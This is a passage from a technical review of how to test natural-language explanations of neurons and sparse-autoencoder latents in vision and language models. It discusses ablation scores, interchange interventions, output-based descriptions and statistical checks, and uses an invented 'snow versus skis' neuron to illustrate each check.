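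The ablation score also cannot show that an explanation names a stand-in concept. It depends only on the activations the explanation predicts, so two explanations with the same predictions get the same score. If "skis" predicts the snow neuron well on the probing dataset, the network will work almost normally when the neuron's activations are replaced with those predicted from "skis".

### Two audits of OpenAI's explanations

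A more direct way to test an explanation is to change the neuron's activations and check whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation predicts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this for explanations GPT-4 had written of neurons in GPT-2 XL, after checking whether they predicted the neurons' activations.

For the first audit, the researchers drew 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one into a sentence. The neurons were active on 64% of these words and phrases, a precision of 0.64. The researchers then searched a large collection of text for words that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. The explanations covered only half of those words, a recall of 0.50. One neuron, explained as "days of the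 week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

This audit is stricter than a correlation in one respect, because it counts any activation above 0, however weak. This is partly why an explanation can have a correlation of 0.8 and still miss half of the words that activate the neuron. Among the 300 explanations, those with higher GPT-4 scores were no more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), but all of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

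The second audit tested whether the network uses these neurons to handle the concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert it at the same neuron while the model runs on the first prompt. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. They call this an interchange intervention, and they count how often the answer changes as predicted.

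The researchers tested groups of neurons, because the model spreads most concepts over many neurons. The groups covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for 27% of explanations. The tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, the researchers swapped a growing share of a layer's neurons, starting with those that had the highest-scoring explanations matching the concept. They compared this with swapping random neurons, and with swapping neurons they had measured to be active on the concept's words and quiet on others.

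Except for numbers, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing them by measured activation worked far better, and in the first layer the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for about 80% of the effect.

This last result shows that knowing when neurons were active did help to find the ones that mattered, so the failure comes at least partly from the explanations. That complicates the lesson usually drawn from the study, that predicting activations tells us little about causes. The comparison favours measured activation, though, because the researchers measured it on the same sentences they used for the test.

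An interchange intervention can also miss neurons that the network needs. If a neuron is equally active for 2000 and 2023, swapping the two values changes nothing, even if the model couldn't recognise a year without that neuron. The explanation "years" means only that the neuron responds to years, not that its activation differs from one year to the next. But the researchers looked for a task in which swapping a single neuron's activation would change the answer and found none, which is a bad sign for treating single neurons as the unit of explanation.

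### When other neurons make up for a change

Changing one neuron may have little effect because other neurons carry the same information. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found this problem in CLIP's image network. The neurons' direct contributions to the output are almost the same for every picture, so they reveal little. Replacing activations with their means captures the whole effect, including through later layers, but those layers partly compensate for the change.

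Gandelsman and colleagues therefore isolated the route that runs from a neuron through the later attention heads, which move information between parts of the picture, and from there straight to the output. For picture $I$, the contribution along this route is

$$\phi(I) = \sum_h\sum_t a_t(I)\,m_{t,h}(I)\,d_h ,$$

where $a_t(I)$ is the neuron's activation at patch $t$ of the picture, $m_{t,h}(I)$ is how strongly head $h$ reads from that patch, and $d_h$ is a direction in CLIP's output that depends only on the weights. They call this the second-order effect.

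CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly when the activations of all the neurons in layer 9 were replaced with their means. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when only the neurons' second-order effects, one route by which they affect the output, were replaced with their means. Removing this one route did more damage than removing all of them because the second-order effects were removed from the output, where no later layer could compensate.

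If later layers repair most of the damage from replacing a neuron's activations with their mean, an ablation score measures how well the explanation preserves the small effect that is left. That is the right quantity for someone who wants to know what deleting the neuron would do, but it may understate what the neuron contributes while the network is working normally.

The second-order effect of each neuron was significant on fewer than 2% of pictures. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the variation in this effect across all the other pictures, for every neuron in a layer at once, accuracy hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the Top Impact figures for ResNet-50, where the strongest 2% of pictures accounted for only about a tenth of a neuron's effect. The two studies differ in the network, the kind of effect and the way they sort the pictures. Top Impact also includes tiny changes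 in the loss, many of which would never change a classification. Weak activations may still affect CLIP's exact probabilities, but most of them seem to have little effect on which class it predicts.

CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe a neuron's effect in words. They approximated each neuron's main output direction by a weighted sum of text directions. One neuron's description included a phrase about a stretch limousine and the single words "yacht" and "cabriolet". But the approximation needed 128 texts per neuron to bring accuracy close to its original level, which is far too many for a person to take in.

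One test of whether the descriptions predicted the network's behaviour was to find words that shared neurons with the wrong class and have an image generator draw those things next to the right one. CLIP classified about 23 of 100 such pictures of dogs as deer, compared with about 6 when the pictures were based on the neurons' total effects and almost none when they were based on random neurons. For the other four pairs of classes, CLIP misclassified only 5 to 8 pictures per 100, so the descriptions captured part of what the neurons do but left out a lot.

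### Does only the layer's output matter?

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early study of SAEs on a one-layer language model, prompted a more radical argument. A layer's activations affect the rest of the network only through what the layer writes to the residual stream. If a difference in the activations doesn't change what the layer writes, it can't affect any later computation, so explaining it doesn't help us understand the model's behaviour.

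A layer with activations $a$ writes $W_{\text{out}}\,a$, so replacing them with predictions $p$ causes an output error of $W_{\text{out}}(a-p)$. Suppose two neurons have the same output weights and activations of 3 and 1. Predicting 1 and 3 gives a summed squared error of 8 but leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the activations still sum to 4. Predicting 3 and 3 halves the squared error but changes the output, because the activations now sum to 6.

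Such harmless errors are common in principle. Many language models have four times as many neurons in a layer as there are entries in the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in the activations add nothing to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the activations still has to use part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations along those directions.

The argument also helps explain some puzzling latents. Anthropic's SAE had hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one that was active on "the" mostly in writing about materials science. This is a strange category of input, but the latent makes more sense in terms of its effect on the output, since it raises the probability of words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering", which often follow "the" in such writing.

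It applies less well to a single neuron than to a whole layer. A neuron always writes in the same direction, and only the amount varies with the input. That amount is proportional to the activation, so any error in predicting the activation changes what the layer writes, unless the neuron's output weights are all 0. Similarly, in the formula for CLIP, fixed directions $d_h$ describe what the neuron contributes, and activations (weighted by attention) describe how much it contributes to a given picture. Someone who knows only the directions can't predict when the effect will occur.

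### Describing neurons by their effect on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions based on what activates a neuron or SAE latent with descriptions based on its effect on the output, in four language models. In each method, a language model writes the description from evidence about the neuron. MaxAct, the usual method, gives it the texts that activate the neuron most. VocabProj gives it the words that the neuron promotes or suppresses most, found by multiplying the direction the neuron writes by the matrix that the model being studied uses to turn its final state into word scores. TokenChange gives it the words whose scores rise or fall most when the neuron is forced to a high activation on 32 random texts.

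The researchers tested every description against both the neuron's inputs and its effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron while the model was writing, did the same for two random neurons, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts matched the description, a choice that guessing would get right a third of the time.

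MaxAct typically did better on the input test and the two output-based methods on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence was usually best on both tests. A description can pass the input test and still predict the strength of the activations badly. The output test is noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, and it pushes neurons to values they may never reach on ordinary text.

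Their best example shows why a description of the output isn't enough. One latent is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Someone with only the output description would expect the latent to matter in military history, and someone with only the input description would expect it to promote business terms. Together, the descriptions suggest that the latent helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Among 100 latents for which both descriptions had passed both tests, the two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different parts of one function, as in this example, and in another 23% the output description was a broader version of the input description. In the remaining 13% the descriptions had no clear connection.

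Output-based descriptions can also help when there are no activations to predict. If a latent is never active on the probing dataset, the variance of its activations is 0 and its FVU is undefined. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" latents from Gemma-2-2B and built prompts from the words each one promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the layers of neurons. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single word. This shows that the latents they activated can be active, but not that they do anything useful in ordinary text.

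### Reading a neuron from its weights

Both kinds of description rely on running the model, or on the output weights alone. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to read a neuron's input and output sides from its weights, without any data. In the language models they study, a neuron has three lists of weights. It computes its activation as

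$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the current state of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a function that is close to 0 for strongly negative values. The third list, $w_{\text{out}}$, is the direction that the neuron writes.

Their method, ROTATE, splits a list of weights $w$ into simpler directions called vocabulary channels. It converts a candidate direction $v$ into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary and looks for a $v$ on which a few words stand out. To measure this, it uses the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores after scaling them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, but if one word in 1,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 998. ROTATE minimises

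$$-\lambda\log\bigl(1 + \text{Kurt}(v)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(v, w),$$

so it prefers directions with a few prominent words but penalises those that move far from the original weights. It then hides the words it has found and repeats the search, 50 times in all.

High kurtosis is a reasonable sign that a neuron represents a single concept. In Llama-2-7B, a typical neuron that earlier researchers had linked to one concept had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. But ROTATE draws its concepts essentially from the model's vocabulary, so it may miss anything that is hard to express in words, such as a position in the text.

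Avrahamy and colleagues checked the channels by removing them from the weights. They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 strongest inputs to the channel it matched best. Removing that channel brought the activation close to 0, and removing a different one left it almost unchanged. The first result is less surprising than the second, because they had chosen the channel for its match to the input. Removing channels still provides evidence that an activation score can't, because it changes the weights that the neuron computes with and shows which of them produce the response.

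They also tested how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover, which they call completeness. For each of 100 random neurons in a layer, they took 100 of its 1,000 strongest inputs and found the best-matching channel for each input. A judge model saw the input and five descriptions, one of that channel and four of channels from other neurons, and picked the one that best explained why the neuron was active. It chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 36% to 49% for descriptions based on SAE latents and 20% for guessing.

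Avrahamy and colleagues are generous in concluding that the channels cover the majority of the neuron's top activations. If the judge recognised the right description in a share $k$ of cases and guessed among the five options in the rest, its accuracy would be $k + (1-k)/5$. Accuracies of 49% and 60% then correspond to $k$ of 36% and 50%. These figures may be too low, because the judge may have missed some correct descriptions. They may also be too high, because the alternatives came from other neurons, so even a vague description could be chosen.

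The test also covers only the strongest 1,000 inputs from a collection of 2 million tokens, and only the gate weights. It has no equivalent for the output side, because a neuron promotes all of its output channels whenever it is active. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, using inputs ranked 100th to 500th, a judge preferred descriptions built from the channels to the best activation-based ones in 63% to 69% of cases. Those inputs are less extreme than the top ones but still far from typical.

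Together, the 50 channels reconstruct a neuron's weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95, which means they account for over 90% of the weights' squared length after the best rescaling. A decomposition can therefore reconstruct a neuron's weights well even when its descriptions let a judge recognise the reason for, at best, roughly half of the strongest activations.

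## What should be checked before a low error is accepted?

An engineer who explains the snow neuron as "skis" can account for 80% of its variance. She has no obvious reason to doubt the explanation, but seven checks could give her one. Four need only ordinary pictures and stored activations, while the others need specially chosen pictures, edited pictures or a change to the network. As before, the numbers for this neuron are invented.

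### The error on new inputs, with an interval

The explanation predicts 0.909 for a picture with skis and 0.011 for any other picture. Suppose the engineer scores it on 1,000 pictures she didn't use for the fit and gets an FVU of 0.20. About 19 of the pictures show snow without skis or skis without snow, and these cause 95% of the error. Another sample might contain 12 or 26 such pictures and give a noticeably different FVU.

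She can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. She draws 1,000 pictures at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the FVU. She repeats this several hundred times and takes the middle 95% of the results as her interval. It would run from about 0.12 to 0.28, or from about 0.17 to 0.23 with 10,000 test pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that interpretability findings need ordinary statistical tests, notes that bootstrapping takes little compute because it reuses stored activations.

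This interval applies to one fixed explanation. When a method picks the best label from a long list, the winner may owe part of its score to luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, a December 2025 paper by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, puts a limit on that luck. Let $M$ be the number of concepts and $n$ the number of inputs, drawn independently from some population. If the score is accuracy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept's score on the sample is within

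$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its score on the population. The proof allows each concept a failure probability of $\delta/M$, so the chance of any failure is at most $\delta$. For 8,438 concepts, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.025, compared with 0.014 for a single concept. The winning label is at most two margins, or 0.05, worse than the best label in the set.

Other scores need more data when concepts are rare. For a concept present in 0.1% of inputs, the margin for AUC is about 32 times as wide, or 0.80, which barely narrows down a score between 0 and 1. Accuracy has the tightest margin, but tests by Oikarinen and colleagues showed that it hardly changes when the labels for rare concepts are wrong. Yan and colleagues have no formula for correlation, but in their experiments its error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

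They don't cover squared error, but the snow neuron's squared errors all lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality behind the accuracy margin also applies to them. For one fixed explanation and 10,000 pictures, it gives a margin of 0.014 on the raw error, or 0.15 on the FVU. The FVU margin is more than five times as wide as the bootstrap's 0.03 because the guarantee has to hold even for the least favourable data.

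A low error with a narrow interval shows that the explanation predicts the neuron's response to new inputs of the same kind, but not why it does. Yan and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it scores well on the whole population, and "skis" does. They motivate their work with a chest X-ray model in which a neuron labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to markings that particular hospitals put on their images. If the markings and the opacity usually occurred together in the population, the wrong label would still meet their definition of faithful.

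### The error at different activation strengths

The mean squared error is 0.105 on pictures where the snow neuron outputs 1, but only 0.008 where it outputs 0. The engineer should then look at the pictures with the largest errors. In about ten of the 1,000 pictures, the neuron outputs 1 and the explanation predicts 0.011. These all show snow without skis, and she would probably notice the snow.

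A low error at every activation strength shows that the explanation covers the weaker responses too, but it may still be vague. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 140 responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths, so "bird" fits its whole range but doesn't predict which birds activate it most. The check also misses cases where the explanation names a different feature that always appears with the real one, because then no pictures are badly predicted.

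### Random and shuffled concepts

Even random concepts explain some of a neuron's variance on the data used for the fit. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $m$ concepts whose scores are unrelated to the neuron. The fit includes a constant, which accounts for the mean, so we can subtract the mean from the activations. This leaves $n$ numbers that sum to 0, which can vary in $n-1$ independent directions.

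Least squares with $m$ concepts reproduces the part of the list that lies along $m$ of these directions and misses the rest. Random concepts favour no direction over another, so each direction holds on average $1/(n-1)$ of the variance. Therefore

$$\text{expected variance explained} = \frac{m}{n-1}.$$

With 50 concepts and 501 inputs, this is 50/500, or 10%. The average is the same if the engineer keeps the real concepts and shuffles the activations among the pictures. Shuffling is a better baseline than inventing concepts because it preserves the neuron's distribution of activations and the overlaps between concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this control for a different question, whether larger models share more neurons with matching responses. When the researchers shuffled the input positions for one model in each pair, the number of matches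 no longer grew systematically with model size.

Searching a large concept set inflates the score further. With 501 inputs, the correlation between a random concept and the neuron has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, so the concept explains 0.2% of the variance on average. But the largest of 8,438 such correlations is typically about four standard deviations from 0, so the concept that produces it explains (4 × 0.045)², or about 3%, which is 16 times the average. The best five concepts found by searching would together explain more than 10%, although the formula gives only 1% for five concepts chosen in advance.

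More data reduces the inflation. On the 35,000 training images that Oikarinen and Weng used, the best of 8,438 random concepts would explain only about 0.05% of the variance. With a few hundred inputs, the engineer needs to repeat the entire search on each shuffled copy, not just refit the concepts selected on the real data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. If $B$ is the number of shuffled copies and $k$ of them score at least as well as the real data, the p-value is

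$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If the real score is better than the scores of all 20 shuffled copies, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. That may be enough for a single neuron. But testing all 2,048 neurons in the last layer of ResNet-50 at a threshold of 0.05 could let about 100 pass by chance, even if no explanation were any good.

"Skis" explains 80% of the variance and easily passes this check. Passing shows that the neuron and the concept are related, so a stand-in can pass it too. It doesn't show that training created the relationship, because a random network's activations also depend on the input.

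*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with probes, which predict a concept from a layer's activations. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer. But the researchers could not statistically distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. So to find out whether training produced a neuron's response, one would have to run the same explanation method on randomised copies of the network.

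### Refitting on resampled data and with other concepts

Yan and colleagues also test whether a method picks the same concept again when the data change slightly. They resample the probing dataset 100 times with replacement and run the method on each sample. They then add concepts to a set, most frequent first, until the set covers a chosen share of the runs. The table shows how often the method picked the most frequent concept and, in brackets, the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of the runs.

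| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% (2.08) | 66.9% (3.11) |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% (1.34) | 51.2% (5.93) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% (6.99) | 53.7% (5.61) |

Neither method was more stable on every network. A label that wins in only 28% of runs is a poor basis for any claim about a neuron, although some competing labels may be near-synonyms. The test is also practical to run. For CLIP-Dissect with about 1,200 concepts, 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time, because the method computes the activations once. With 20,000 concepts, the running time more than doubled.

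A stand-in concept can be stable across resampled datasets. Each new dataset is drawn from the original pictures, so skis still appear in about 90% of the snow pictures. "Skis" has a correlation of 0.89 with the neuron, so if the next-best concept had a correlation of 0.6, "skis" would be chosen almost every time.

Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that their collection contains the right concept, but they assume that the right concept is in the concept set and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by a fixed amount. The first assumption is false when "snow" is missing from the set. Their proof also seems to treat each of the 100 runs as using fresh data, although all of them reuse the same probing dataset.

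The engineer therefore has to change the concepts as well as the data. If she refits with a concept set from another source and that set contains accurate scores for "snow", "skis" disappears from the explanation. If "skis" keeps its weight, the result doesn't depend on one vocabulary or on one network's scores for skis. Both sets could still lack the right concept, which is more likely if the same people or similar models produced them.

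Oikarinen and Weng's two variants, LE(Label) and LE(SigLIP), provide this kind of comparison for real neurons. When two such explanations differ, the engineer should first compare their predictions, since different words can describe the same responses. For instance, one class label is "leporid", the family that includes rabbits. If both explanations predict equally well, she should report both.

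### Pictures that separate snow from skis

The engineer breaks the usual pairing by collecting 100 pictures each of snow with skis, snow alone, skis alone and neither. Half of the pictures activate the neuron, so its variance is 0.25. With the original weights, the "skis" explanation has a mean squared error of 0.45 and an FVU of 1.81, much worse than predicting the mean. Refitting the weights would not help, because skis are equally common here with and without snow.

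If "skis" had passed, the engineer would know that it predicts the neuron even without snow. But she can only separate skis from concepts she has thought of. The neuron might respond to something else that usually accompanies skis, such as people in helmets.

Searching for pictures of the proposed concept is easier, but it tends to preserve the usual pairings. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tested 20 labels by retrieving pictures with each label as the keyword and comparing the neuron's activation on them with its activation on pictures for other keywords. The difference was significant for 19 labels. The label "skis" would probably pass too, because most pictures returned for that keyword also show snow.

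The verification step in the March 2026 paper by Ji and colleagues has the same weakness. They select neurons whose activation at the 99th percentile is more than ten times the median, and take the 20 pictures that activate each one most. They crop these pictures to the active region, group similar crops and use CLIP to propose two labels per group. A text-to-image model then generates pictures of each label. A generated picture counts as activating the neuron if the neuron's activation exceeds the level that only 1% of the probing pictures reach.

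The method discards labels that do badly on this test, which accounts for nearly half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50. Without that step, its activation rate falls from 86% to 73%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Selecting neurons with a clear preference may also have contributed. The rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generated pictures.

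A high activation rate is good evidence that pictures of the concept activate the neuron. But if the image generator drew snow in 91% of its pictures of skis, those pictures would activate the snow neuron 91% of the time, and the label "skis" would pass. Asking the generator for "skis on grass" or "a snowy field with nobody in it" would make the test much stronger. The activation rate also doesn't show what else activates the neuron, because it is measured only on pictures of the proposed concept.

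### Editing one concept at a time

Pictures with skis may differ from pictures without them in many other ways. Comparing a picture with an edited copy in which only the skis have been added or removed avoids most of these differences. Erasing the skis from a snowy picture leaves the neuron's activation at 1, although the explanation predicts a drop of 0.898. The explanation also predicts that adding skis to a summer meadow will raise the activation by 0.898, but it stays at 0.

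The engineer needs both edits. Suppose another neuron outputs 1 if a picture shows snow, skis or both. Erasing the skis from a snowy picture has no effect because the snow is enough, but adding skis to the meadow raises the activation from 0 to 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem inside a network. Two components copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. An explanation that includes either component alone reproduces the output perfectly. Switching on each component separately while the input is off shows that each can turn on the output.

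Editing also leaves traces, so the engineer should make control edits, such as erasing a rucksack of about the same size. Hesse and colleagues used random patches for this purpose when looking for concepts that suppress neurons. If only the edits to skis change the activation, and by the predicted amount, then something about the skis affects the neuron. It could still be a part or property that other objects share, such as long parallel lines.

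### Replacing the neuron with its prediction

For the last check, the engineer feeds the predicted activations to the later layers and calculates the ablation score. If the network's output is equally sensitive to errors on every picture, "skis" scores about 0.80 on ordinary pictures, so a stand-in can pass this check too.

She can make the check stricter by repeating it on the 400 pictures that separate snow from skis. On those pictures, the prediction has an average error of 0.5, the same as using the neuron's mean, so the ablation score falls to 0. A high score on both sets would show that the prediction can replace the neuron even when snow and skis don't appear together. It would not show how the neuron affects the output, or what happens when other neurons change at the same time.

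### Reading the results together

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, suggests that scores alone miss many failures. Three experts diagnosed the explanations of 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B in stages, looking at the activating texts, three independent explanations and several scores. A rule that used only scores classed 58% of the latents with no coherent pattern as "well-explained" and correctly identified only 10% of them, while the experts correctly identified 67% to 87%.

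Overall, though, each expert scored only slightly better than the rule (0.37 to 0.41 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect), partly because a classifier extended their judgements to latents they hadn't inspected. Pooling the three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62. The reference labels came from a language model and one of the researchers, so they are not an independent ground truth.

For a single neuron, the engineer can compare the results of her checks with these patterns. "Skis" matches the fifth row.

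| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The score is no better than with shuffled activations | There is no evidence that the concept is related to the neuron |
| The error is low on the fitted inputs but high on new inputs of the same kind | The explanation fits quirks of the data |
| The average error is low, but the error is high at some activation strengths | The explanation covers only part of the neuron's responses |
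| Another concept set gives a different explanation with an equally low error | The neuron is predictable, but the concept remains undecided |
| The error is low on ordinary inputs but high where the usual pairings are absent, and edits have no effect | The concept is a stand-in |
| Edits change the activation as predicted, but the ablation score is low | The concept affects the neuron, but the explanation misses activations that matter to the output |
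| The explanation passes every check | On inputs like those tested, the concept or something the edits changed with it affects the neuron, and the prediction preserves most of the neuron's effect |
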